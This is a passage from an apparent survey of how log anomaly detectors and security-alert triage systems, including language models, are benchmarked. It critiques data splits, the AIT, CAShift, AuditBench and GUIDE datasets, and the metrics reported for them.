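Word-based XGBoost drops from joint first place on HDFS to last, while logistic regression on counts, the simplest of the six, rises from fifth to first. This may be because logistic regression gives each event type its own weight, so it can still score a new combination of familiar events, whereas trees can learn rules that fit particular combinations.

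The new ranking is far from certain, though. The standard deviation across the five runs is 0.103 for logistic regression on counts and 0.235 for word-based XGBoost, and Xiao and colleagues report no significance tests. Because some groups are very large, the test set held from 13 to 31 per cent of the sessions, and the prevalence of anomalies in it ranged from 2.5 to 7.0 per cent. Assigning a few large groups to training instead of test, or the reverse, could change the result.

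The thresholds became less reliable, as did the rankings. At the threshold that worked best on validation data, word-based XGBoost's mean F1 fell from 0.998 to 0.318. An operator who set the threshold on known patterns would have had a much worse detector than they would expect from its AP of 0.624.

Repetition also makes labelling errors more harmful. When Le and Zhang mislabelled 1 per cent of the training data by marking a few anomalies as normal, LogRobust's F1 on HDFS fell by 37 per cent. They attribute this partly to the many duplicate sequences, since one wrong label can contradict the right labels on identical sessions.

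Scores this close to the maximum make it hard to rank detectors on a random split. Ali and colleagues divided the normal and anomalous cases between training and test data in fixed proportions, and found that supervised traditional and deep methods performed very similarly on HDFS, Hadoop, BGL and Thunderbird. That supports their advice to consider methods that need less computation, such as random forest, but it doesn't show that the methods would perform equally well on new patterns. Detectors trained only on normal data did significantly worse, even though their test set was easier in one respect. It contained 20 per cent of the normal cases and 90 per cent of the anomalies, which on HDFS raises the share of anomalies from 2.9 to about 12 per cent and so tends to raise precision.

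### BGL after the cutoff

For BGL, Xiao and colleagues trained on the first 70 per cent of the 100-line windows and tested on the rest. The score of count-based XGBoost fell from 0.998 to 0.448. New templates probably explain much of the drop. The parser had found 1,524 templates by the cutoff, and another 1,222 appeared during the test period. Of the anomalous test windows, 55.5 per cent contained at least one new template.

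The count-based detectors and the LSTM treat every template missing from the training data as the same "unknown" event, so they can't distinguish a new disk error from a new routine status message. The word-based detectors can represent a new template if it shares at least one word with the old ones. Of the 1,222 new templates, 804 did, and the other 418 each became a vector of zeros. Word-based XGBoost kept an AP of 0.676, the best of the six. But logistic regression on the same word vectors came last, at 0.205, so the words were only useful with a suitable classifier.

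Xiao and colleagues then rebuilt the word vectors from the full list of templates, including those from after the cutoff. Word-based XGBoost's AP rose from 0.676 to 0.796 without any added labels, so leaking only the wording of future messages can raise a score by 0.12.

The parser also affects the score. Most parsers have a similarity setting that determines how alike two messages must be to share a template. Across three settings and a second parser, Drain3, word-based XGBoost's mean AP ranged from 0.617 to 0.741, while count-based XGBoost's stayed between 0.432 and 0.460. The word-based detector scored higher every time, but someone comparing it with a detector from another paper could easily mistake a difference in parsing for a better model.

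Le and Zhang found larger effects on some detectors. On Spirit, DeepLog's F1 was 0.61 with the parser Drain and 0.76 with the parser IPLoM, although Drain was among the most accurate in a separate comparison of parsers. Drain often splits one kind of message into several templates, and DeepLog treats the extra templates as new events.

A single cutoff also gives the result for only one period. Xiao and colleagues repeated the BGL test with four cutoffs, each time testing on the next tenth of the log:

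| Training data | Anomalous test windows | Counts, XGBoost | Words, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50% | 1.3% | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| First 60% | 10.8% | 0.376 | 0.663 |
| First 70% | 13.2% | 0.588 | 0.760 |
| First 80% | 5.9% | 0.332 | 0.776 |

The ranking reverses in the earliest period, where count-based XGBoost is ahead. Someone who tested only on that period might have chosen it, but its AP drops to 0.376 in the next period, despite more training data. The amount of training data, the prevalence and the share of known templates all change from row to row, so the table cannot show which of them caused the reversal.

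### Moving a detector to another system

A SOC that starts monitoring a new system has no labelled history for it and may want to reuse a detector trained elsewhere. Count-based detectors can't be transferred directly between the HDFS and BGL datasets, because the two have different templates. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained word-based XGBoost on one dataset and tested it on the other.

When trained only on HDFS data, the classifier reached an average precision (AP) of 0.191 on BGL, where random ranking would give 0.10. Of the BGL templates, 91.7 per cent contained no word from HDFS, so about two-thirds of the BGL windows became identical vectors of zeros, which the classifier cannot rank against one another. When it was trained on BGL and tested on HDFS, AP was 0.089, against 0.03 for random ranking.

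Xiao and colleagues next gave the word model the other system's templates, without labels, and used those templates to decide which words were rare. AP rose to 0.325 on BGL and 0.142 on HDFS. Adding the templates but keeping the old word weights raised AP on BGL (to 0.297) but lowered it on HDFS (to 0.039).

They also asked what a reviewer would find if they had time to inspect only the top 1 or 5 per cent of the ranking. The counts below are calculated from their average precision and recall at each cutoff when the detector had both aids.

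| Tested on | Budget | Cases to inspect | Anomalies found | Share of all anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 1% | 475 | about 210 | 4.4% |
| BGL | 5% | 2,374 | about 750 | 15.7% |
| HDFS | 1% | 5,751 | about 1,150 | 6.8% |
| HDFS | 5% | 28,753 | about 3,700 | 22.1% |

Recall at 1 per cent is low partly because there are more anomalies than places in the top 1 per cent. BGL has 4,802 anomalous windows, so even a perfect ranking could put only 9.9 per cent of them among the first 475. On HDFS, a perfect ranking would find 34 per cent of anomalies with the smaller budget and all of them with the larger one, so the detector is much further from the ideal there. Results also varied widely between runs. On BGL, an average of 45 per cent of the windows ranked in the top 1 per cent were real anomalies, with a standard deviation of 31 points.

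The same percentage can also produce different workloads. On BGL, 5 per cent comes to 11 windows a day, which one person could inspect. On HDFS, which covers a much shorter time, it comes to more than 740 sessions an hour.

### What each split can stand for

A random split reasonably models some real jobs. After an outage, for example, engineers might label a sample of the log and have software sort the rest. Both parts come from the same period, so they share many patterns, as the training and test data do in a random split. A random split is a poor guide to how well the detector will work next month, especially if the software that produces the log is about to change.

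The group-disjoint split tests whether a detector can classify behaviour it has no example of, which a SOC would want to know about when facing a new kind of attack. It probably underestimates everyday performance, because real systems repeat themselves. When Talukdar and colleagues ordered the HDFS blocks by their first timestamp and tested on the last fifth, their detector's F1 fell only from 0.984 to 0.930. Theirs is a different detector, and the whole log covers less than two days, but the later blocks evidently resembled the earlier ones. On BGL, which covers seven months, the same change of split lowered its F1 from 0.965 to 0.870.

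A chronological split most closely matches installing a detector and never retraining it. Many operators would retrain it, and Xiao and colleagues' series of cutoffs models that better, provided that correct labels for recent logs are available when the detector is retrained. In a SOC they may not be, because an intrusion can go unnoticed for months.

The transfer test represents a detector's first days on an unfamiliar system. It is fair to let the detector read that system's templates in advance if the SOC would have them before scoring begins. However, Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker who can influence those unlabelled logs could change the vocabulary and word weights without altering any labels. They did not test such manipulation, or how the detectors would handle attacks on cloud services that change from week to week.

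## Logs recorded during attacks, and language models that read them

To test whether a detector finds intrusions, researchers need logs in which they know which lines an attacker caused. Working networks rarely supply such logs, because an organisation can't be certain that everything else on its network was harmless during the recording, and its logs often contain personal data that it cannot publish. Landauer, Skopik and colleagues (2022), in *Maintainable Log Datasets for Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that simulated logs are the best option for such tests, although they only imitate real activity. Several later benchmarks build on their dataset, AIT-LDSv2, from the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT).

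### A staged break-in

Landauer and colleagues used virtual machines to build eight versions of a small company's network. Each has an internal zone with a WordPress site and a file share, an outer zone with mail, VPN and cloud-storage servers, and a simulated internet. Scripts fill in the details from templates, so the versions differ in addresses, number of employees (10 to 24) and attack settings. Each simulation ran for four to six days in early 2022.

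The simulated employees are programs that operate a web browser. On the cloud-storage site, for example, one logs in, sometimes with the wrong password, then opens a folder or shares or deletes a file, pausing between clicks. Each employee has a role, working hours and usual contacts.

On one of the last two days, a script breaks in:

1. It connects through the VPN with stolen credentials and scans the network for machines and services.
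2. It requests thousands of web addresses from the WordPress server and checks the site's plugins for known flaws.
3. It exploits a flawed plugin to upload a web shell, a page that lets an attacker run commands on the server.
4. It copies the site's scrambled passwords and cracks one.
5. It logs in as that user and takes full control of the server.

Another program sends files out of the file share hidden in DNS requests, which computers normally send to look up the address of a website. It runs from the start of the simulation and stops after one to three days. Landauer and colleagues intended this to mislead detectors that rely on an attack-free training period. Such a detector learns the theft as normal behaviour, so only the end of the theft appears unusual.

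After each run, scripts collect the attacker's addresses and the start and end times of every step, and insert them into labelling rules. One rule labels every DNS entry that contains the attacker's domain. The rules cover ten attack steps in eight log files. Landauer and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks also left traces in other files, which have no labels.

### How an unmatched alert becomes benign

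The companion dataset, AIT-ADS, contains alerts instead of log lines. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023) created it with three detectors, as they describe in *Introducing a New Alert Data Set for Multi-Step Attack Analysis*. Wazuh compares log lines with expert rules, Suricata does the same with network traffic, and AMiner learns normal behaviour from the first two days and flags departures from it. Together they raised 2,655,821 alerts. Many are benign positives, triggered by harmless events such as an hourly antivirus update or an employee opening a mailbox.

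Slides on the dataset by Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2024) describe two ways to label its alerts. One counts every alert within an attack step's time window as part of the attack. This mislabels ordinary alerts that fall inside the window and attack alerts that arrive after it. The other matches each alert to an event. A Wazuh or AMiner alert contains a log line, so a program can check whether that line has an attack label. The program matches Suricata alerts to events by protocol, addresses, port and time. Event matching is more exact, but it depends on complete line labels and leaves some alerts unlabelled.

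Tsegai and colleagues, whose triage benchmark uses the AIT data, count alerts on files without labelling rules as benign. If a step of the break-in leaves a trace in one of these files and Wazuh raises an alert on it, a triage system that correctly escalates the alert gets a false positive, which lowers its precision.

Some alerts from the DNS theft are hard to label by either method. In all eight networks, AMiner detected the end of the theft and kept reporting unusual DNS volumes until the simulation ended. The attack caused those alerts, but it was already over, so there is probably no malicious line to match them to. Suricata detected the theft itself in only two networks, because the attacker's domain there ended in ".biz", which one of its rules treats as suspicious. In a third network, the company's own domain ended in ".biz", and the rule fired on that instead.

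Results on AIT-ADS also depend on which part of it a test uses. According to the Austrian Institute of Technology's *AIT Alert Data Set* page, the quietest network produced 45,544 alerts and the busiest 634,246. The four networks in which the attacker scanned extensively account for 87 per cent of all alerts, so a test that pools all eight networks largely measures how a system handles scans. The share of alerts that belong to the attack also varies between detectors. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026), which found no other existing alert dataset that met its requirements, treats each detector's alerts separately. In its selection, 7,661 of 23,116 Wazuh alerts (33 per cent) belong to the attack, compared with 44 of 9,186 Suricata alerts (0.5 per cent).

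### What the scripts leave out

Landauer and colleagues compared their simulated users with real people, which few makers of such datasets do. The real users averaged 306 DNS events a day for the company's services, and the simulated ones 307. But the real users were teams in a one-day security exercise who spent their time hunting malware and hardly used the file share. The match suggests that the amount of simulated activity is realistic, but it is weaker evidence about variety, which matters more for false alarms. The simulated employees use mail, WordPress, cloud storage, websites and remote logins, but none of them, for example, travels abroad with a work laptop.

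The simulations are also too short to meet Landauer and colleagues' own requirements, which include several daily and weekly cycles so that a detector can learn that an event is unusual for a Sunday. Six days is less than one weekly cycle. According to FKIE-CAD's data sheet *AIT Log Data Set*, every machine runs Ubuntu Linux, so the data cannot be used to test detection on Windows.

The scripted attacker leaves more traces in the logs than a careful intruder would. During the scan for hidden pages, requests to the WordPress server rise from several hundred an hour to more than 5,000. An attacker who has copied scrambled passwords can crack them on their own computer, which leaves no trace in the victim's logs. Landauer and colleagues scripted this option too, but they ran the version that cracks the passwords on the company's server because the dataset needed detectable traces. The attacker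 steals the VPN credentials before the recording starts.

*A Modular Framework for Rapidly Building Intrusion Predictors* (2025) points out that all eight networks contain the same sequence of nine attack stages. Training on seven networks and testing on the eighth therefore tests whether a detector works on a new network, but not whether it can detect a new kind of attack. *DeepChronos* (2026) uses only network traffic, so it had to exclude the stages that leave no trace in it.

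The Austrian Institute of Technology's newer dataset, *Cyber Attack Manifestations* (2026), is much more varied, covering 81 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, again on Linux. The attacks ran on an otherwise idle network, which makes their traces easier to label but leaves little ordinary activity for measuring false alarms.

### CAShift and changes in normal behaviour

The software in the AIT networks stays the same throughout, but cloud services change often, and each change alters what normal logs look like. In *CAShift*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured how much these changes harm attack detection. They ran web applications on Kubernetes, which manages containers (isolated packages for running programs), and recorded system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system's kernel. The dataset has 27,000 normal traces and either 2,000 or 2,500 attack traces (the paper gives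 both figures).

The 20 attack scenarios use published exploits and known weaknesses. Ten target the applications, for example by injecting database commands. The other ten target the cloud system they run on, and several of these escape from a container to its host machine.

Yu and colleagues trained eight detectors on normal logs from WordPress 6.2, then changed the application, the WordPress version, or the cloud architecture (the software that runs the containers), one at a time. The table shows F1 scores for five of the detectors and the mean for all eight.

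| Detector | No change | Jinja2 | Joomla | WordPress 4.8 | WordPress 5.6 | gVisor | CRI-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| LogAnomaly | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| LogAD | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Autoencoder | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
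| Mean of all eight | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

An autoencoder compresses a log and tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal logs, it reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly, and the size of the error is the anomaly score. A variational autoencoder also keeps the compressed logs close to a standard statistical distribution. It performed best on new applications, but no detector performed well on a new architecture (the last two columns). LogAD had the largest single drop, from 0.96 to 0.62.

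Performance fell mainly because of false alarms. DeepLog's recall stayed above 0.90 under every change, but its precision fell from 0.96 to 0.52 in the worst case. With gVisor, the variational autoencoder caught nearly every attack but raised about one false alarm per attack. Since the test has roughly as many attack traces as normal ones, flagging every trace would have worked about as well. In a live cloud, where attacks are rare, the same rate of false alarms would produce far more false alarms than real detections. These results may also overstate performance, because Yu and colleagues tried various settings for each scenario and report the best result.

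They then retrained the two autoencoders on subsets of the new logs, chosen by several methods. Retraining on a random half of the available logs raised the variational autoencoder's F1 from 0.67 to 0.94 on gVisor and from 0.69 to 0.90 on CRI-O. Too little new data could make it worse, as on Jinja2, where its F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.67 after retraining on a random tenth of the logs. The plain autoencoder's F1 recovered to 0.89 on gVisor with one selection method but barely improved on CRI-O, and every form of retraining lowered it for both new applications.

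Training took about a minute on one graphics processor. Labelling takes more work, because someone has to confirm that the new logs contain no attack before the detector learns them as normal.

### Language models trained to classify logs

One reason to use language models as log detectors is that they can draw on the wording of new messages, as word-based XGBoost did on BGL. A fine-tuned detector is an existing language model trained further on labelled logs. LogLLM (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) passes each message through BERT, a small model that turns text into numerical vectors. A version of Llama, a larger model, then labels the whole sequence of messages as normal or anomalous.

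LogLLM's scores come from HDFS, BGL, Thunderbird and Liberty. The anomalies in these logs are system failures, so a high score is poor evidence that a language model can recognise an intruder.

*Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) is closer to security work because it builds its training data from AIT-LDSv2. Its model first learns about logs from many kinds of systems, then trains on a balanced mix of attack and normal examples. The balance gives it enough attacks to learn from, but a test set with the same balance would inflate precision.

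### A benchmark for investigating audit logs

General-purpose language models can also read logs without any extra training. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five of them on audit logs, which record what each program on a computer reads, writes, starts and connects to. Their benchmark, AuditBench, has four tasks:

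- Decide whether an alert is a real attack or a false alarm.
- Find lateral movement, where an attacker moves from one machine to another.
- Find persistence, meaning changes that let an attacker come back later.
- Find data theft, and name the stolen files.

Of the 51 scenarios, 25 are new recordings from virtual machines on which the researchers either carried out a known attack technique or did something harmless, such as writing Python scripts or playing Sudoku. The other 26 come from OpTC, a public dataset that the US defence research agency DARPA released in 2020. Good labels are scarce in this area. *Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) notes that DARPA released an earlier collection without any labels. OpTC has a written timeline of its attacks, but the times were often several seconds off, so three researchers searched the logs for each event by hand.

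Long logs do not fit into a model's input, so Anand and colleagues split them into chunks and give the model one chunk at a time. The table shows total results across both data sources, with the logs in a compact format. Each cell gives the number of attacks found, then the number of false positives.

| Model | Alert decision | Lateral movement | Persistence | Data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks to find | 10 | 24 | 9 | 7 |
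| GPT-5 | 10, 15 | 2, 3 | 5, 3 | 7, 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7, 12 | 5, 12 | 7, 8 | 5, 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10, 134 | 11, 45 | 8, 42 | 7, 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10, 133 | 12, 41 | 7, 25 | 7, 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10, 24 | 5, 19 | 4, 18 | 3, 5 |

The two Gemini models found every attack in the alert task, but they also flagged about 80 per cent of the 166 harmless chunks. The scoring favours models that flag many chunks, because it counts an attack scenario as found if the model flags any of its chunks, even one that contains only routine activity.

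For the other tasks, Anand and colleagues divide false positives by the number of log lines, which produces very small percentages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's false-positive rate for lateral movement on OpTC was 0.05 per cent, but it produced 33 false findings and 6 correct ones from logs that cover little more than eight minutes in total. Anand and colleagues assume that an analyst already has a reason to look at those minutes. A SOC that ran the same model over all its logs would get more findings than its analysts could handle.

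All five models date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so current models probably make fewer errors. Sensitivity to the test setup may take longer to disappear.

#### Data format and prompt

The compact format turns the raw log into a list of actions, each linking a program to a file, a network connection or another program. In one case it reduced three minutes of Windows logs from 1.78 million lines to 3,189. Llama 4 did better with the compact format on all four tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well on all four with raw logs, which raised its F1 for persistence from 0.47 to 1.00. These comparisons use only the Linux scenarios, with one to five attacks per task, so a single extra hit can change a score a lot.

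Chunk size had a similar effect. With the default chunks of 400 lines, both Gemini models found all five data thefts in the new recordings, but with chunks of 200, 800 or 1,600 lines they found only two or three. Anand and colleagues nevertheless describe performance as fairly stable across sizes.

A second version of the prompts described the attackers' methods in more detail and told the models to ignore some harmless activity, such as temporary files. GPT-5 mini's F1 for data theft rose from 0.12 to 0.62 and Llama 4's from 0.04 to 0.40, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 in the alert task fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Part of the gain may not carry over to new logs, because the researchers revised the prompts after studying false positives from two of the benchmark's own scenarios for each task. A SOC could tune a prompt in the same way, but it would need to test the prompt on new cases to measure the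 improvement.

#### Errors and explanations

The five models rarely produced the same false positives. With the compact format, 350 false positives came from only one or two models, and 19 came from four or all five. Anand and colleagues suggest combining models to reduce false positives, but they did not test this. Requiring several models to agree could also discard real attacks, particularly in lateral movement, where no model found more than half.

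In 18 of the 19 shared errors, the models' written reasoning relied heavily on names. Several models treated a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as suspicious, and GPT-5 mini treated a file called "login_keys_64bit.bat" as a sign of password theft. Attackers might avoid detection by choosing dull file names, but the benchmark does not include deliberate evasion. Four of the 19 cases were hard to judge, such as switching off system integrity checks, which OpTC labels as benign but some security teams would want to investigate.

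When a model did find an attack, its explanation was usually sound. Another language model graded the explanations from 1 to 5 by comparing them with a description of what the attacker had done. The averages ranged from 3.79 for alert decisions to 4.64 for lateral movement. Two researchers graded 30 explanations, and the automatic grades were within one point of their consensus 93 per cent of the time. Nobody graded the explanations that models gave for false positives, though these explanations would make up most of what an analyst using the Gemini models had to read.

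#### Memorised logs

OpTC had been public for years when these models came out, so their training data may have included it. If memorisation had helped much, the models might have scored higher on OpTC than on the new recordings. The best F1 was lower on OpTC for three of the four tasks and higher for data theft. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because OpTC's scenarios differ in other ways and include far more harmless activity, which by itself lowers F1. A direct test would compare a model's answers on the original logs with its answers on a copy with the names, times and addresses changed. AuditBench is now public too, so future models' training data may include its new recordings.

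## Incident triage on customers' records, and how internal data differ from public data

Researchers who stage an attack know which log lines the attacker caused, but they have to simulate the rest of the activity. Records from working SOCs show real activity, but their labels are only what busy analysts decided at the time. Freitas and Gharib used such records from Microsoft's customers to build and test Copilot Guided Response, a feature of Microsoft Defender launched in April 2024. It suggests a triage label for an incident, points to similar past incidents and recommends actions such as isolating a machine.

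### How Copilot Guided Response labels an incident

Each geographic region has its own copy of the system, to comply with privacy rules. It retrains every week and processes new alerts every 15 minutes. The triage part works as follows:

1. Each alert becomes a row in a table. The row gives the organisation, detector, product, category and severity, plus 67 numerical features that Microsoft's security researchers helped to design.
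2. Any detector or organisation with fewer than ten alerts gets a shared generic value. A region can have more than 100,000 detectors, too many for the computers to handle separately.
3. Each remaining value gets its own column, which holds a 1 if it applies to the alert and a 0 if not.
4. The system adds up the rows of all alerts in the same incident.
5. It keeps at most 1,000 randomly chosen incidents for each combination of detectors and grade.
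6. Principal component analysis compresses tens of thousands of columns into about 40, which retain 95 per cent of the variation.
7. A random forest predicts one of the three triage labels.
8. The customer sees the prediction only if the model is confident enough.

Before compression, the accountant's two alerts would form one row with a 1 for the travel detector, a 1 for the file-access detector and some values identifying her firm, but nothing about her travel plans.

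The training and test incidents both come from the sample capped in step 5, so common, repetitive incidents make up a smaller share of the test than of a real queue.

### A macro-F1 of 0.87 and a coverage of 41 per cent

In the offline test, the model labels every graded incident. Its average macro-F1 across 12 sampled regions is 0.87, with regional scores from 0.84 to 0.91. In the live product, Freitas and Gharib set the confidence threshold so that recommendations are right 90 per cent of the time. At that setting, the system labels 41 per cent of incidents and leaves the rest to the analyst.

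The introduction to their paper gives this result as "87% precision and 41% recall", but the 41 per cent is coverage, which means that the model gave no answer on most incidents. A recall of 41 per cent would mean that it had mislabelled most attacks. The two figures also come from different settings, since the precision of 0.87 is from the offline test with full coverage. An F1 score calculated from them would be 0.56, which describes neither setting.

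Out of 1,000 incidents, the live system would label about 410, and about 41 of those labels would be wrong. At Freitas and Gharib's average prevalence, 190 of the 1,000 incidents would be true positives. They do not report how the errors divide between the labels, so anywhere from none to all of the 41 errors could be attacks that the system called harmless.

### The confusion matrix

Freitas and Gharib publish the offline confusion matrix for Region 2, which had the best macro-F1 of the 12.

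| Analysts' grade | Predicted true positive | Predicted benign positive | Predicted false positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 929 | 170 | 50 | 1,149 |
| Benign positive | 62 | 4,748 | 45 | 4,855 |
| False positive | 66 | 221 | 2,869 | 3,156 |
| Total | 1,057 | 5,139 | 2,964 | 9,160 |

They describe the mislabelling of true positives as rare, at 2.4 per cent. This figure is a share of all incidents, (170 + 50)/9,160, but 8,011 of those were not true positives, so the model could not have missed an attack in them. The model mislabelled 220 of the 1,149 true positives, or 19 per cent. Measured as a share of all incidents, the error rate would be only 12.5 per cent even for a model that never predicted "true positive".

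If a SOC closed every incident that the model labelled as a benign or false positive, it would close 8,103 incidents, and about one in 37 would be a true positive. If it closed every incident unread, one in eight would be a true positive. The model has a macro-F1 of 0.91, but it does worst on true positives, the most important label, with an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.95 for benign positives and 0.94 for false positives.

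Customers see only the confident predictions, so the share of attacks mislabelled on their screens may be lower than 19 per cent.

### Analysts' verdicts as ground truth

In Region 2, 498 of the model's 614 errors (81 per cent) involve benign positives, either as the analysts' grade or as the model's prediction. Freitas and Gharib attribute this mainly to the lack of a standard definition, which leads to inconsistent grading between and within SOCs. One SOC might grade the accountant's business trip as a benign positive, while another might call it a false positive because nobody did anything wrong.

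If that explanation is right, some of these errors reflect how incidents were graded more than how well the model performed. But the 498 include 170 of the 220 missed true positives. Some of those may be real attacks, and others may be staged tests that one SOC grades as true positives and another as benign. The matrix does not distinguish between them.

Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that leaving out ungraded incidents introduces some bias, because analysts do not grade every type of incident. The omission could be large. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) cites earlier work which found that large organisations receive up to 232 incidents a day and never resolve 51 per cent of them. A test on graded incidents would overstate the model's performance if analysts mostly grade the easy ones, and would over-represent attacks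 if they mostly grade the worrying ones.

Some companies label alerts according to what analysts do with them. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) used six months of alerts from Sophos, a security firm that monitors other organisations' systems. Its model predicts whether an analyst will add an alert to an investigation. Any alert left out is immediately labelled benign, so if an analyst overlooks an attack, a model that detects it is counted as wrong.

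A model can also influence its own future labels. Turcotte and colleagues' system was already closing alerts automatically, so they removed those 728,834 alerts from the data to avoid training it on its own decisions. Analysts may also accept a recommendation on the screen without much checking, and their grade then looks like independent agreement. Copilot Guided Response retrains on customers' grades every week, so it may have this problem.

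### GUIDE, the public extract

Freitas and Gharib also released GUIDE, an anonymised dataset that anyone can download. It covers two weeks in Region 2 and contains about 1 million incidents with customers' grades, from 6,100 organisations and 9,100 detectors. The incidents comprise 1.6 million alerts, which are based on 13 million pieces of evidence, such as addresses, files and user accounts. In a two-week sample from the same region, Freitas and Gharib counted 4.7 million incidents. If the two periods were similar and GUIDE has all the graded incidents, customers graded about one in five.

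Freitas and Gharib put 70 per cent of the data in the training set and 30 per cent in the test set. They stratified the split by grade, organisation and detector, so the proportions of each are similar in both sets. A model is therefore tested on customers and detectors that also appear in the training set, in the same fortnight. This is a reasonable test for a product that already has a customer's history, but it doesn't show how the model would perform with a new customer or in later months. Testing the first would require held-out organisations, and testing the second would require a chronological split.

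#### How much the organisation predicts

Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, wanted real data for testing a triage agent and examined GUIDE's training set of 707,108 incidents from 5,340 organisations. They measured uncertainty about an incident's grade as entropy, which is zero if every incident has the same grade and 1.58 bits if the three grades are equally common. The entropy in GUIDE is 1.50 bits, and knowing which organisation an incident came from removes 1.03 bits, or 69 per cent. Several large organisations gave every incident the same grade.

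Within an organisation, looking up how it had previously graded the same detector predicted the grade with 91.1 per cent accuracy. Across organisations, the ten features that Liu and Wang tried did no better than always guessing the most common grade. They concluded that the labels reflect organisations' policies and paused their planned study on GUIDE.

Part of the 69 per cent may reflect real differences between organisations, which use different products and attract different attackers. One might have almost nothing but harmless alerts from a single noisy detector. Liu and Wang also used only summary features of the alerts, and other features might transfer better. Still, a high score on GUIDE can come from learning customers' habits. In the Region 2 matrix, Copilot Guided Response has an accuracy of 93.3 per cent, only slightly above the lookup's 91.1. The two samples differ, so the figures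 are not directly comparable, but the lookup predicts grades well without any investigation.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. Freitas and Gharib include the organisation among the features so that the model can learn each SOC's tendencies. A customer who always dismisses a certain detector's alerts may want software that does the same. But if the customer is wrong about that detector, the model will repeat the mistake and be scored as correct.

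#### Priority labels

A true positive can be trivial, so an analyst cannot tell from triage labels which incident to open first. In their 2026 paper, Freitas and colleagues added priority labels for 499 of GUIDE's organisations. Security experts reviewed each organisation's whole queue and ranked the 20 incidents that most needed attention. They had the full security context, including details missing from the public data.

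Freitas and colleagues used these rankings to test a formula adapted from BM25, which search engines use to rank documents. The formula adds up scores for an incident's components, such as its detectors and attack techniques. Rare components score higher, and each repeat of a component adds less than the one before. For an incident of average length, with their settings, a component has a weight of 1 if it occurs once, 1.5 if it occurs twice, and 2.5 if it occurs ten times. The weight never exceeds 3, so a noisy detector cannot push an incident to the top just by firing repeatedly.

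They tested the same formula on the live queues of 1,000 customers, with separate expert rankings. The table gives the percentage of each method's top ten that was also in the experts' top ten.

| Ordering | Live queues | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| By time | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| By number of alerts | 46.7 | 28.1 |
| TF-IDF (rare components earn more, but repeats do not level off) | 73.7 | 70.0 |
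| BM25 | 78.6 | 96.3 |
| BM25, at most three components of each kind per alert | 79.3 | 98.9 |
| Microsoft's full system | 92.8 | not tested |

BM25, the best public method, scores 98.9 per cent on GUIDE, so a better method could show only a small improvement there. On live queues it scores 79.3 per cent. Freitas and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because GUIDE is an older snapshot, from before customers added so many noisy custom and third-party detectors. That probably explains part of the gap. But less noise alone would not explain why sorting by time, by number of alerts or by TF-IDF works worse on GUIDE than on live queues, so something else in GUIDE must suit BM25 in particular.

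The full system adds a table of multipliers that Microsoft's researchers use to raise or lower the weight of particular components. This table accounts for most of the rise from 79.3 to 92.8. Microsoft keeps it secret, so outsiders can reproduce the formula but not the full system.

#### Anonymisation and language models

To protect customers, Freitas and Gharib replaced sensitive values such as names and addresses with random identifiers and added noise to the timestamps. A random forest can still learn that a particular detector usually raises false alarms, because the detector keeps the same identifier throughout the data. A language model can infer little from a random identifier, though it might have inferred a lot from the original file name or command text.

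In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) rejected GUIDE for this reason and generated their own alerts in a small lab. They selected 178 alerts, 104 from staged attacks and 74 from harmless activity. Some of the harmless activity was deliberate, such as downloading EICAR, a file made for testing antivirus software. They labelled these alerts false positives, but under the three-label scheme an alert on a test file would be a benign positive.

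GPT-4o, a model from 2024, caught 98 of the 104 attacks but also flagged 52 of the 74 harmless alerts. Its F1 was 0.77, compared with 0.74 for flagging every alert. The highest F1 came from a support vector machine, a much simpler method, trained on the words of other alerts from the same lab. Newer language models would probably do better. The lab's alerts also contain clues that a real network's wouldn't. As Rieger and colleagues acknowledge, most of them came from a well-known library of attack tests, and the lab's domain was called "soclab.internal".

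Liu and Wang found similar clues in OTRF, another public collection, which contains lab recordings of attacks on Windows. In the part they examined, a rule that checks only whether a task or service has the name of a Windows component classified 44 of 46 alerts correctly. Six of the eight attacks had the names of the tools used to carry them out. These lab sets include the text that GUIDE lacks, but unlike GUIDE, they don't contain real activity.

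### CORTEX and its production records

One possible compromise is to pseudonymise the records but keep their text. For *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) worked with the firm Fluency Security to collect several thousand investigations from working SOCs. They replaced usernames, machine names and network addresses but kept the structure of the records. Each record contains the raw alert data, the analyst's queries, what the tools returned and the final verdict, so it shows how the analyst reached the decision. Wei and colleagues announce a public release of the dataset.

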